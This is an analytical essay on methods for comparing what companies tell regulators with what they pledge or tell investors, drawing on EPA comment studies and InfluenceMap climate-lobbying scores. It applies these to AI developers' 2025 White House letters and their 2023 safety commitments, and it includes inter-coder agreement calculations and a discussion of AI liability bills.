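Coleman (2015), in *Two Audiences, Two Stories*, concludes that a company that warns the EPA of harm but doesn't warn its investors is either exaggerating to the EPA or hiding a risk from investors. He suggests that the annual reports may be the honest account, because misleading investors can lead to a lawsuit while there is "no penalty for deceiving regulators". The quoted claim is too strong, since a knowingly false statement of fact to a federal agency can be a crime. But a gloomy forecast is rarely provably false, so the practical difference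 he describes is real.

Three lawyers and managers published replies in 2017, and all three accepted that the gap existed. The sharpest objection to his conclusion is in *Puffery or Promises* (Wong, 2017). Brian Wong, an SEC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, points out that counting positive and negative statements can't show that any one of them was false. In his example, a company could truthfully say that it is proud of its flexibility and believes it can adapt to a proposed rule better than its competitors, and also that an identical rule raised production costs by 37 percent at its overseas factory.

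Wong sorts such statements by how courts treat them. A false statement of fact can be fraud, and so can an opinion if the speaker doesn't sincerely hold it or if it leaves out facts that undercut it. A prediction that turns out wrong usually isn't fraud if it came with proper warnings. Courts dismiss very vague optimism as puffery, or sales talk. Coleman's codes don't separate these categories, so a boast about being ready for new rules can count as a prediction that compliance is feasible.

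Wong also explains why an honest annual report might lack detail. It has to include what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and regulators discourage companies from obscuring that with trivial information. This suggests an innocent explanation that Coleman's two options leave out. A fuel rule could cost a company the size of ExxonMobil a lot of money and still be too small to matter to its shareholders. The company would then be justified in complaining to the EPA without mentioning the complaint in its annual report. This explanation is less convincing for a company that told the EPA it could not comply at all.

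Alan Horowitz, a former head of safety, health and environment at the drug company AstraZeneca, writes in *More Walk, Less Talk* (2017) that technical staff assess a proposed rule and lawyers draft the comments, often without talking to the colleagues who prepare the annual report. He says these teams judge risk by different methods and don't understand each other's language. He sees the resulting differences between the comments and the annual report as a sign of organisational complexity more than of duplicity.

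But poor coordination alone would make companies inconsistent in both directions, and 13 of the 16 opponents leaned the same way. Horowitz's explanation, that the teams have different jobs, accounts for the direction better. People who write to the EPA advocate for the company, while those who write the annual report decide which risks the law requires them to disclose. This is close to Coleman's account of incentives but doesn't suggest that anyone planned the mismatch. Coleman himself notes that different lawyers may draft the two documents. A count of statements can't settle what anyone intended. A researcher would need drafts, emails or testimony showing who had seen both documents.

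In *A Bridge Too Near* (2017), Jeffrey Smith, a retired partner at a New York law firm, doubts that the comparison would help officials much in practice. He suggests that the language of regulation and the language of securities law may differ so much that a regulator would learn little from even a dramatic inconsistency. He also thinks that comparing statements to only two audiences is too narrow, because companies now describe themselves differently in environmental reports, on websites and in legally required filings.

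Smith's examples provide stronger evidence than Coleman's comparison of two sets of predictions. In the early 1990s, International Paper urged shareholders to reject an environmental proposal, saying it was already handling such matters in an appropriate and timely way. Its annual filing showed that it had pleaded guilty to felonies and agreed to pay large fines. A federal court called the company's account "flowery corporate happy-talk", and an appeals court agreed that it was misleading. The judges could check the company's description against a criminal record.

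### Attaching the investor disclosures

Coleman proposes that agencies ask companies to attach the relevant passages from their investor disclosures to their comment letters. This would take little work because the companies have already written those passages. An agency could promise to give particular attention to comments that include them. If a company left them out, the agency could respond to a warning in the company's comment by pointing out that the company's own disclosures did not support it. Coleman thinks no further penalty would be necessary.

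The comparison could also help a company whose fears are real. Coleman looked at Ameren, an electricity supplier in Missouri and Illinois. Ameren had warned that an EPA plan to cut power plant emissions put reliable supply at risk. In its annual report, it was milder about reliability, saying only that it was evaluating the effects, but it also told investors that the plan might require about $2 billion of new generating capacity by 2020. An official who read both statements would have good reason to take the cost seriously and to ask more questions about the threat to supply.

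He would also use the letters to check what companies tell investors. The SEC could insist that a company disclose to investors any risk that it stresses to another agency, and shareholders who lost money from a new rule could cite the company's letter in court. A company that told regulators and investors different things would then risk losing credibility with the EPA and being sued by investors. Robert Rosen, who reviewed the study for Jotwell in 2018, liked its question but was less confident that such lawsuits would keep companies honest with regulators.

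Wong's reply supports a modest version of the proposal. An agency can discount a comment without proving fraud, because it decides how much weight each comment deserves, and courts generally accept that decision if the record reasonably supports it. An agency could therefore treat a company's dire warnings sceptically when the company is reassuring its investors. Wong worries that if courts treated every forecast as a promise, companies would tell both agencies and investors less. Companies could also respond by adding vague warnings to their annual reports, which would make the reports match their comments without making either more informative.

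The proposal only works for companies that report to investors, which is a serious limit for AI developers that remain private.

### Scoring lobbying against climate pledges

Coleman compared two sets of forecasts, neither of which was a promise. InfluenceMap's work is closer to comparing the positions companies file with regulators against their pledges, because InfluenceMap examines whether companies that promise to cut their own emissions also support policies meant to cut emissions generally.

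Its staff collect public evidence of how a company engages with climate policy, often several hundred items. The sources include consultation responses, documents obtained through freedom of information requests, executives' speeches, financial filings, social media posts and the company's website. Staff compare each item with a benchmark and score it from +2 to −2. If the benchmark is a government proposal, a company that argues for strengthening it gets +2 and one that supports it in general terms gets +1. An unclear position gets 0. Support with conditions that would weaken the proposal gets −1, and outright opposition gets −2.

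The benchmark depends on the subject. InfluenceMap normally uses the proposal itself when the subject is a specific proposal from a government body responsible for carrying out the Paris climate agreement. For broader questions, such as the future role of natural gas, it uses summaries of what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has said about limiting warming to 1.5°C. Most evidence now falls under the IPCC benchmarks.

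The scores feed into an organisation score from 0 (full opposition to science-based climate policy) to 100 (full support). Consultation responses and statements by top managers carry the most weight, and positions on specific policies count for more than general statements about climate change. Evidence counts for less as it ages and drops out after five years. A company that barely engages with climate policy gets no organisation score.

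A separate relationship score, also from 0 to 100, covers the company's trade associations. InfluenceMap scores each association as it scores companies, then weights that score by how powerful the association is and how close the company is to it. A seat on the association's board strengthens the relationship, and a clear public statement of disagreement with the association weakens it.

InfluenceMap combines the two scores into a total and assigns one of 16 performance bands, from A+ (95 or more) to F (below 25). Each band in between covers five points. A total of 75 or more (band B or better) means broad support for policy in line with the Paris agreement. A total below 50 (band D or worse) means increasingly obstructive lobbying.

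Unlike Coleman's method, this one scores how strongly a company supports or opposes a policy. But it separates the two audiences less cleanly, because the lobbying score also draws on websites and social media posts, where companies advertise their climate pledges. Giving consultation responses more weight reduces this overlap but does not remove it. InfluenceMap says its system should give the same result whoever does the scoring. A published rate of agreement between scorers, like Coleman's, would help test that.

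### How many companies were at risk of "net zero greenwash"?

InfluenceMap's *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023) applied these bands to 293 of the world's largest companies. It classed a company as at risk of "net zero greenwash" if the company had announced a net zero or similar target and its total fell in band C or below. Net zero means cutting greenhouse gas emissions until removals balance whatever remains. The report found 58 percent of the companies at risk, with 21.5 percent at significant risk (bands D to F) and 36.5 percent at moderate risk (bands C to D+).

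These are percentages of all 293 companies, including the 13 percent that had no target and so could not be at risk. Among companies with a target, about two-thirds were at risk. Readers can work out the number of companies in each group from the report's percentages and averages.

| Type of target | Companies | Significant risk | Moderate risk | Total at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own net zero or similar target | 232 | 60 | 102 | 162 (70%) |
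| Target approved by the Science Based Targets initiative | 22 | 3 | 5 | 8 (36%) |
| All companies with a target | 254 | 63 | 107 | 170 (67%) |
| No target | 39 | – | – | – |
| All companies | 293 | 63 | 107 | 170 (58%) |

The measure is meant to detect mismatches between targets and lobbying, so it counts only companies with targets. A company that lobbies hard against climate policy can therefore leave the list by dropping its target, even if its lobbying doesn't change.

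The headline figure also depends on InfluenceMap's decision to count the moderate group as at risk. Companies in that group have totals between 50 and 65, on the supportive half of the scale, and InfluenceMap itself describes them as supporting some climate policies and not others. If only the significant group counted, the share of companies with targets that are at risk would fall from two-thirds to a quarter. The total also includes the relationship score, so a company can be rated at risk partly because of what its trade associations said.

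Companies with a target approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, an outside body that checks corporate climate targets, did much better than those that had only announced one. Companies that let outsiders check their pledges may take them more seriously. But only 22 of the companies had approved targets. The initiative had also stopped approving targets from oil and gas producers in 2022, so the difference may partly reflect which industries could take part.

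InfluenceMap also counted the pages on each company's website that used terms such as "net zero" or "carbon neutral". The number of pages had almost no relationship to the company's total score. The correlation was 0.11, so the page count accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in scores. Page counts are a crude measure of commitment, since large companies have large websites, and 22 percent of the companies had 83 percent of the pages. Still, the result does not support the idea that companies that talk more about net zero also lobby for it.

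Ten companies appear as case studies of significant risk. ExxonMobil, which has a net zero target for 2050, opposed the EPA's proposed limits on power plant emissions in 2023. Delta Air Lines, which has the same target date, opposed a cap on flights at Amsterdam's main airport. Stellantis, the carmaker that owns Peugeot and Jeep, promised to reach net zero by 2038 and opposed an EU proposal that all new cars and vans emit no carbon dioxide from 2035. These cases aren't equally strong, since Stellantis could believe in its own deadline and still think a legal one three years earlier came too soon.

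### European companies since 2019

InfluenceMap's *European Industry and the EU's Climate Policy 2024–29* (2025) found that corporate lobbying had become much more supportive of climate policy. The report covered nearly 200 companies based in the EU, Britain and a few neighbouring countries. The share whose lobbying was fully in line with science-based benchmarks rose from 3 percent in 2019 to 23 percent in 2025, while the share clearly out of line fell from 34 to 13 percent. Among 80 trade associations, the share fully in line rose from 2 to 12 percent.

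The share of companies at least partly in line rose to 52 percent. The 2019 figure was 24 percent according to the briefing and 27 percent according to the press release, InfluenceMap's *Significant Jump in Large EU Companies Supporting Climate Policy Since 2019* (2025).

This update measured lobbying without comparing it with pledges, so it can't show directly whether fewer companies were at risk of greenwash. It does show that companies' policy positions can change a lot in six years. A researcher who compared a 2019 pledge with a 2025 consultation response, or a 2019 response with a 2025 pledge, could easily mistake a change of position for a contradiction. Comparisons over time also need a consistent standard, but InfluenceMap has shifted much of its scoring from government proposals to IPCC benchmarks since it began in 2015.

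### Whose idea of good policy?

InfluenceMap calls its method "policy neutral" because it measures companies against standards set by governments and the IPCC, but a company's score can depend on which standard InfluenceMap chooses. It doesn't use a government's proposal as the benchmark if the government has left the Paris agreement, if the proposal clearly conflicts with IPCC guidance, or if corporate lobbying has already changed the proposal significantly. As of November 2019, it treated the EPA as a body that had rejected the agreement, so a company could not earn a good score just by supporting the agency's climate rules. The exception ends if the country rejoins the agreement, as the United States did in February 2021.

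These exceptions prevent a company from scoring well by supporting a policy that it had lobbied a government to weaken. But they also mean that the scale measures support for ambitious climate policy, and a company can oppose a particular measure without opposing the goal. The IPCC describes its reports as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, so turning them into a scoring guide takes some interpretation.

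For example, the 2025 briefing reports that several trade associations asked the EU to rely on investment incentives and to weaken or avoid binding rules. InfluenceMap counts this as out of line with the science, because the IPCC found that deep emission cuts need carbon pricing, direct regulation and public investment together. An association would lose the same points whether it believed, rightly or wrongly, that incentives would cut emissions faster or only wanted to protect its members' profits.

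Some companies object to their ratings on similar grounds. According to e-mc2.gr's *European firms ramping up lobbying for climate action, report finds*, Lufthansa was among the worst-scoring companies in the 2025 analysis, partly because it had lobbied against an EU requirement to use sustainable aviation fuel. The airline replied that it didn't oppose the requirement and wanted "competition-neutral implementation". Enagás, a Spanish gas network operator, answered criticism of its lobbying on methane leaks by saying it had embraced the EU's methane rules. Companies have an obvious interest in describing opposition as a concern about details, but some of these concerns are genuine, and a score of −1 can reflect either.

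Calling a company's lobbying "greenwash" also assumes that its net zero target commits it to supporting climate laws, but the target is a promise about the company's own emissions. InfluenceMap bases the link on a UN expert group, which said in 2022 that a company with a net zero pledge must align its lobbying with that goal, including through its trade associations. That standard is reasonable, but many of the companies never promised to meet it. A low score is therefore better evidence that a company lobbied against strong climate policy than that it broke a promise.

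The objection is weaker against comparisons between companies, since the same benchmarks apply to all of them. Readers who reject the benchmarks can also check the evidence, because InfluenceMap's website shows the passage behind each score, a link to the source and the scorer's comment. They could score the same statements against something else, such as the exact wording of each company's own pledge.

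## How can a comment letter be compared with a pledge?

A researcher comparing a comment letter with a pledge has to find what the company promised to do and what it asked a government to require, then check that both concern the same practice. Coleman's fuel study and InfluenceMap's climate scores each do part of this, but neither compares a filing with the exact wording of a promise. For AI companies, the obvious place to start is the collection of letters that the White House gathered in early 2025 for its AI Action Plan. Researchers at Harvard Kennedy School have labelled all of these letters by general outlook, but not by what each company would accept as law.

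### The 2025 responses as a dataset

The White House science office issued its request for information on 6 February 2025 and accepted responses until 15 March. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, has posted 10,068 of them online, after staff removed duplicates, off-topic submissions, and proprietary or sensitive personal material. The collection therefore can't show how big any letter-writing campaign was, and a gap in a company's letter could be a redaction. That is unlikely for OpenAI's letter, which states on its first page that it contains no confidential information (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also announced its proposals on its own website on the day of the letter, so the letter had a public audience as well as an official one.

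Individuals wrote most of the responses. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance specialists, counted about 755 from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organisations.

The companies' letters are unusually easy to compare because they all answered the same question within the same five weeks. But the question was slanted, since officials wanted ideas to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. A company that wrote about power plants and export controls but not safety testing may only have been answering what officials asked.

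### How the Harvard study labelled the letters

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a language model to read and classify every response. The model recorded who wrote the response, whether the writer belonged to Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil Society, and which two of six "AI worldviews" the text expressed. It also gave a one-sentence reason for its labels and decided whether to keep or discard the response.

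The researchers first compared two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models agreed on about 99 percent of the labels for institution type and about 85 percent of those for worldview. The researchers chose Gemini for the full run because it cost much less. They added counterexamples and tie-breaking rules to the prompt to help separate overlapping worldviews. Gemini discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including a plea to bring data centres to Utah. The researchers then corrected a few labels by hand, such as moving a Microsoft engineer's personal opinion from Big Tech to Civil Society.

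That left 16 responses from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society. The researchers also read 45 submissions closely themselves, including all 16 from Big Tech. The other 29 came from smaller technology companies, venture capital firms, trade associations, other businesses, universities and advocacy groups.

| Worldview | What the label means | Large technology companies the researchers link to it |
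|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, competitiveness, less regulation | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon |
| Responsible AI Advocate | Fairness, transparency, accountability | Microsoft, IBM, Intel, Google |
| Open AI Innovator | Open-source models and shared data | Meta, IBM, Intel |
| Safety Advocate | Preventing catastrophic and long-term risks | Anthropic, Intel |
| Public Interest AI | Rights, inclusion, public welfare | None |
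| National Security Hawk | AI as a strategic asset | Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic |

Almost all the industry letters supported American leadership in AI, and most favoured light regulation. Anthropic was the main exception on regulation, because it asked for mandatory testing. Many companies also wanted federal law to override state law, which is known as pre-emption. They disagreed about much else. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while Microsoft and IBM argued that people must trust AI before they will adopt it, and favoured voluntary standards and good documentation. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. True Ventures called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". Companies rarely mentioned discrimination, which was a central concern for civil rights groups.

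The study gives no error rate against human labels, and agreement between two models doesn't rule out errors, because both can make the same mistake. The categories are also awkward for studying lobbying. Civil Society includes trade associations, banks and private citizens, so the totals count a software lobby group together with a civil rights organisation. Any technology company outside the list of sixteen counts as Small Tech, which would include Nvidia.

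### Worldviews are too broad to test a promise

A worldview label such as "accelerationist" describes a letter as a whole, so it can't be compared directly with a pledge about a particular practice. Carvão and colleagues apply that label to OpenAI's 2025 letter to the White House, and OpenAI promised in 2023 to have its new models red-teamed. These don't conflict, because a company can want faster construction and no state AI laws and still red-team every model it builds. To look for a contradiction, a reader would need to compare the pledge with what OpenAI wrote in the letter about compulsory testing, if anything.

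The labels also don't clearly separate voluntary action from required action. In their prompt, the researchers listed "regulatory frameworks" and "institutional accountability" among the phrases typical of a Responsible AI Advocate. They placed IBM in that group, although it preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory third-party audits. A company that asked for mandatory audits could easily receive the same label.

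A comment's framing can also affect its label. The researchers told Gemini to choose National Security Hawk when a comment stressed American leadership in international competition, and not to choose Responsible AI Advocate for such a comment just because it mentioned risk governance. Since the White House had asked about dominance, a company that began with China and then requested strict testing could get the same label as one that began with China and requested nothing.

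Du and colleagues sorted letters by whose interests the writer was advancing, and noted that a pro-management letter may support a rule that makes compliance simpler. Their method works well for studying interests, but comparing letters with pledges requires a separate code for each practice.

### Has anyone paired filings with pledges?

No published study appears to have matched AI companies' filings with their pledges practice by practice. A few projects have done something close.

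*Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, charts which policy proposals OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic supported in 2023. The work took nine person-hours, and the table puts pledges and filings in the same cell. It counts all three companies as supporters of red-teaming before release. For Google, it cites the White House pledge, whereas Anthropic had also said that such testing should be mandatory. A reader who sees only the total of three can't tell whether a company promised to do the testing, asked for a law requiring it, or both.

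*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares pledges with conduct. It scores 16 companies on how well public documents show that each kept its 2023 commitments. The average was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The paper turns vague commitments into questions that a coder can answer, but it doesn't examine what the companies asked governments for.

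The closest match is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, one of which covers engagement with safety legislation. The index concludes that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and "legislative stance".

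This conclusion may be right, but a reader can't trace it to particular promises. The experts gave one grade for a group of ten indicators, with no fixed weights, and the policy evidence mixes company letters with trade group positions, political spending and an executive's social media post. The table of policy positions gives the conclusion little support in xAI's case. It lists a post by Elon Musk in favour of SB 1047, the California safety bill vetoed in 2024, and every other xAI entry reads "No public stance".

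### A comparison in five steps

The more detailed method below combines elements from these studies. It is an illustration rather than an established method, and nobody has yet tried it on a full set of filings.

A researcher would first split each pledge into single practices. Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. The red-teaming commitment, for example, became three indicators: internal testing, external testing, and coverage of all the risks the text lists. The excerpts have to come from the version the company signed. When eight more companies, including IBM, signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope from models more powerful than any on the market to models more powerful than the company's own best. IBM's pledge therefore covers a different set of models from Anthropic's, which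 was signed earlier.

Some practices won't apply to every company. Wang and colleagues found an average score of 92 percent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies without audio or image models passed automatically. The average among the eight companies with such models was 84 percent. Marking a practice as not applicable avoids these automatic passes.

The second step is to find what the company wrote about the same practice. The letter must represent the company's position. Du and colleagues counted a letter as corporate only if the writer's job title suggested authority to represent the firm, so an engineer writing alone counted as an individual. The letter and the pledge must also address the same practice. IBM's 2023 pledge covered red-teaming, whereas an audit may check paperwork and procedures without attacking the model. The researcher should therefore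 list IBM's preference for voluntary assessments over mandatory audits as unmatched, not as a contradiction of the pledge.

Next, coders give each matched passage one of four codes. In the invented examples below, a company has pledged to publish safety test results with every new model.

| Code | What the company tells the government | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a duty | The law should require at least what the company promised | "All developers should have to publish their results." |
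| Supports a narrower duty | The law should require part of it, or only under extra conditions | "Developers should publish a summary for their largest models." |
| Silent | Nothing about a legal duty, even if it praises the practice | "We are proud to publish our results." |
| Opposed | The law should not require it | "Publication should remain voluntary." |

The last two examples are easy to confuse. A company that describes its own good practice has taken no position on a law, but one that asks the government to keep the practice voluntary has opposed making it a legal requirement. If a letter contains both support and opposition, the coders should record both, because averaging them would misrepresent the company's position.

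The fourth step is to match dates and jurisdictions. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed SB 315, an Illinois frontier safety bill, in 2026. Because positions can change that much in two years, a reviewer should compare each filing only with the pledges in force on the day the company sent it.

Jurisdiction complicates the comparison, because a company may accept a federal duty and reject the same duty from a state. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI's letter to the White House suggested relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models. This is a request for pre-emption of state rules in general. It is fairer for coders to record it once, under pre-emption, because counting it as opposition to every practice OpenAI had pledged could produce thirty contradictions from one request.

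Two people should code everything separately before they discuss it. Wang and colleagues did this for all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and each coder had to supply a source and a quotation for every score. They also refined their criteria as disagreements came up, which is sensible in a first attempt but allows the results to influence the criteria. A later study could settle the criteria on a trial batch and then keep them fixed.

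### One letter, coded by hand

Anthropic's response to the White House is a useful test case because Carvão and colleagues single it out as the most safety-minded of the large companies' letters. In a passage they quote, Anthropic wrote that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems for these risks".

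The matching pledge is the July 2023 red-teaming commitment, which Anthropic signed. It matches in date because it was still in force in March 2025, and in jurisdiction because both documents concern the US federal government.

Anthropic asked for a legal duty to test models internally for national security dangers, but only if there was already evidence of a critical risk. The 2023 promise covered every new model above a certain level of capability, with or without such evidence, so the right code is "supports a narrower duty". A second coder might reasonably choose "supports a duty" because Anthropic probably thought the evidence already existed. Coders should agree in advance on how to handle such cases, and the safer rule is to code only what the company wrote.

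The 2023 commitment also covered risks to society, such as bias. The quoted sentence covers only national security, so the letter is coded "silent" on societal risks unless Anthropic raised them elsewhere in it.

External testing is the hardest of the three to code. The sentence doesn't specify who should do the testing. Elsewhere in the letter, Anthropic asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tests models, and to work with developers through memoranda of understanding, which a company can decline to sign. Anthropic therefore supported outside testing but didn't ask that companies be required to allow it, so the code is again "silent".

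The letter is "narrower" than the pledge on one practice and "silent" on two, and does not contradict the pledge on any of them. A researcher who counted silence as divergence would still report a mismatch on two of the three practices, and one who also counted narrower support would report a mismatch on all three.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two coders each read 50 passages and choose the same code for 42, or 84 percent. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If both coders mark most passages as silent, they will often agree even if neither reads carefully.

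Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It starts from how often each coder uses each code. Say the first coder marks 30 passages as silent, 15 as narrower, 3 as opposed and 2 as supporting a duty, while the second marks 30, 14, 3 and 3. If they chose at random in those proportions, both would pick "silent" with probability 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.36. The same sum for the other codes gives 0.084, 0.0036 and 0.0024, and the total is 0.45. Kappa is then the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

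κ = (0.84 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.39 / 0.55 ≈ 0.71

The coders achieved about 71 percent of the possible improvement over chance. Under a common rule of thumb, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement, but 0.71 is below the usual standard of 0.8. The estimate is also rough because it is based on only 50 passages. A standard approximation gives a margin of error of about 0.18 either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.89.

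Correcting for chance can change how a published agreement figure looks. Wang and colleagues' two coders gave the same first score in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6 percent, which the researchers describe as substantial agreement, but they didn't correct for chance. Chance agreement is high when there are only two possible scores. If both coders awarded points in about 53 percent of cases, as the final scores did, they would have agreed about half the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.51, or "moderate" by the same rule of thumb. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording, and all of them discussed each disputed score before settling it. Still, the level of initial agreement suggests that AI pledges are difficult to code even before anyone adds a second document to interpret.

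A single kappa can also hide the errors that matter most. In the example, each coder marked only three passages as opposed. They could disagree about all of these and still match on 42 of the 50 passages. A study that reports contradictions should therefore publish a separate agreement rate for the "opposed" code.

### How much depends on silence

Suppose the coders resolve their disagreements and have 3 passages that support a duty, 14 that support a narrower one, 30 that don't address it and 3 that oppose it. The share of divergent passages then depends almost entirely on which of these categories the coders count as divergent.

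| What counts as divergence | Divergent passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition only | 3 of 50 | 6% |
| Opposition only, with silent passages left out of the total | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Opposition or narrower support | 17 of 50 | 34% |
| Opposition or silence | 33 of 50 | 66% |
| Anything short of full support | 47 of 50 | 94% |

A critic of the industry could report 94 percent and a company's spokesman 6 percent using the same codes. The safest course is to publish all four counts and exclude silence from the headline figure.

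Existing studies treat silence in different ways. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero when they found no public evidence that it had kept a commitment. They wanted companies to show what they had done, but they acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Scoring silence as zero has the largest effect on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero there, and some of them may protect their weights well but prefer not to describe how.

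Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), an earlier table of company positions, lists xAI's position on the EU's AI Act as "No publicly available information found". The 2026 index replaces this search result with a claim about the company, "No public stance", which a search can't establish.

The 2026 index also lists "No public stance" for OpenAI on SB 53, the bill that became California's frontier AI law. A separate entry on pre-emption quotes a letter that OpenAI sent to California's governor while SB 53 was before the legislature, urging him to align with federal and global frameworks and not to add separate state requirements. A coder who looked only for the bill's name would record no stance, while one who considered what the letter would mean for the bill might record opposition.

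A company's silence about a practice is more informative when the government asked about that practice. If an agency proposes a rule on publishing test results and asks for comments on each clause, a company that skips the main clause has probably done so deliberately. The White House asked an open question in 2025, so companies may have left out a practice because they had limited space and other priorities. Coders could record whether officials had raised the practice, to distinguish companies that avoided a question from those that were never asked.

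### Letting a language model do the coding

A language model can read 10,000 letters in less time than a person needs for a few dozen, but it is more accurate at some tasks than others. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,260 public comments about a US rule on which foods shops must stock if they accept food assistance benefits. They checked the results against 150 comments they had coded themselves. The models correctly identified support or opposition 91 to 96 percent of the time. When the models had to choose a comment's main argument from an expert list of 17 categories, accuracy fell to between 41 and 70 percent.

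To compare a letter with a pledge, a model must first recognise which practice a passage concerns and then judge the company's position on a legal duty. If it gets the practice wrong, its judgment of the position is useless. A model can do one of these tasks well and the other badly. Mistral's model was the most accurate on support and opposition when it could describe arguments in its own words, at about 96 percent, but the least accurate on the expert categories, at 41 percent. Its score on those categories hardly changed over ten runs, so consistent results from repeated runs don't show that a model is accurate.

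Even an accurate model can badly distort a count of rare events. If three of the 50 passages are truly opposed, a model might find all three, wrongly mark two others as opposed, and code the rest correctly. Its accuracy would be 96 percent, but two of the five contradictions it reported would be false. People should therefore check every passage the model marks as opposed, as well as a random sample of the rest, where any opposition it missed would be filed under another code.

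Najera and colleagues suggest using several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. With the expert list, all four models chose the same category for only 30 percent of comments. They split between two categories on 49 percent and among three or four on 12 percent, and on the remaining 9 percent they disagreed about whether the writer supported the rule. This is a good use of limited reading time, but some of the comments on which the models agree also need checking, because models can make the same mistake.

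People who check a model's labels should code the text themselves first, because their judgment is a weaker check once they have seen the model's answers. In a smaller test with 40 comments, Najera and colleagues showed one human annotator the labels that models had produced. The annotator revised 21 of the 40 original labels, and 12 of the revisions matched a model's suggestion. Some revisions were probably improvements, and the size of the effect is uncertain because the test used only one annotator and included many difficult comments.

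Models may also recognise the company. Carvão and colleagues let Gemini use file names, which often identify the submitter, while it chose each letter's worldview. A model trained on years of news about Anthropic and OpenAI could label a letter based partly on the company's reputation. Researchers can test for this by removing the company's name and checking whether the model codes the letter differently. Google's model also labelled Google's own letter. There is no sign that it did so unfairly, but researchers could easily check by using another developer's model.

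Researchers can also test the model by changing "should be required to" to "should be encouraged to" in a passage and checking whether the model assigns a different code. They can have it quote the words that support each code, then use a text search to confirm that those words are in the letter.

People could do all of the coding for the largest developers. At least nine companies both signed the 2023 commitments and sent letters that Carvão and colleagues read closely: Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. With 30 practices each, that makes 270 pairings, fewer than the 480 that Wang and colleagues' two coders scored by hand.

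## Do companies' filings on liability match their pledges?

AI companies have never pledged to pay for harm, so no filing on liability can contradict a specific pledge. But a company's request for a law that would excuse its own carelessness would be hard to reconcile with a promise to develop AI safely. OpenAI came closest to making such a request in spring 2026, when it supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from lawsuits over some catastrophes. It disavowed that protection in May. Anthropic opposed the bill, and in 2024 it had asked California to tie a developer's liability to the quality of its safety plan.

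Legislatures and courts set most liability rules, so agencies seldom ask for comments on them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from letters and testimony on state bills. Some comes only from spokespeople's statements to reporters, which don't count as filed positions.

### Four ways to decide who pays

Suppose a terrorist uses a frontier model to help make a nerve agent that kills 150 people. The developer's staff had skipped a safety test that most competent laboratories run. Whether the victims' families can recover money from the developer depends on the rule a court applies.

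| Rule | When the developer pays | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care, and that failure caused the harm | It pays if the families prove that the test would have prevented the attack |
| Strict liability | Its product or activity caused the harm, however careful it was | It pays without proof of carelessness |
| Safe harbour | Only if it did not follow set procedures | It depends on whether the procedures included the skipped test |
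| Immunity | Never, or only for extreme misconduct | It probably doesn't pay |

Negligence, the usual American rule for accidents, would be hard to apply here because the terrorist's crime comes between the developer's mistake and the deaths. Courts often excuse a careless defendant when someone else's crime intervenes, unless that crime was foreseeable.

Strict liability covers oil spills and nuclear accidents (PPC Land, 2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026) supported an Illinois bill that would extend it to companies whose chatbots hurt people. Even under strict liability, victims in product cases normally have to show that the product was defective.

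Ohio has had a safe harbour for data breaches since 2018. A company whose cybersecurity programme follows a recognised standard can use that as a defence if customers sue. The best-known immunity in technology is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

### What the Illinois shield would have done

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. It concerned only "critical harms", meaning disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted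 without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The developer would not have been liable for such harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report at release summarizing its test results.

Under the Illinois bill, a developer that ignored its safety plan before release would normally have lost the liability shield, which is a form of enforcement. Promises about its conduct after release, such as monitoring for misuse, did not count in the same way. News coverage tended to miss the duty to follow the plan. Munis (2026), for example, writes in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill had no measure to enforce the plan.

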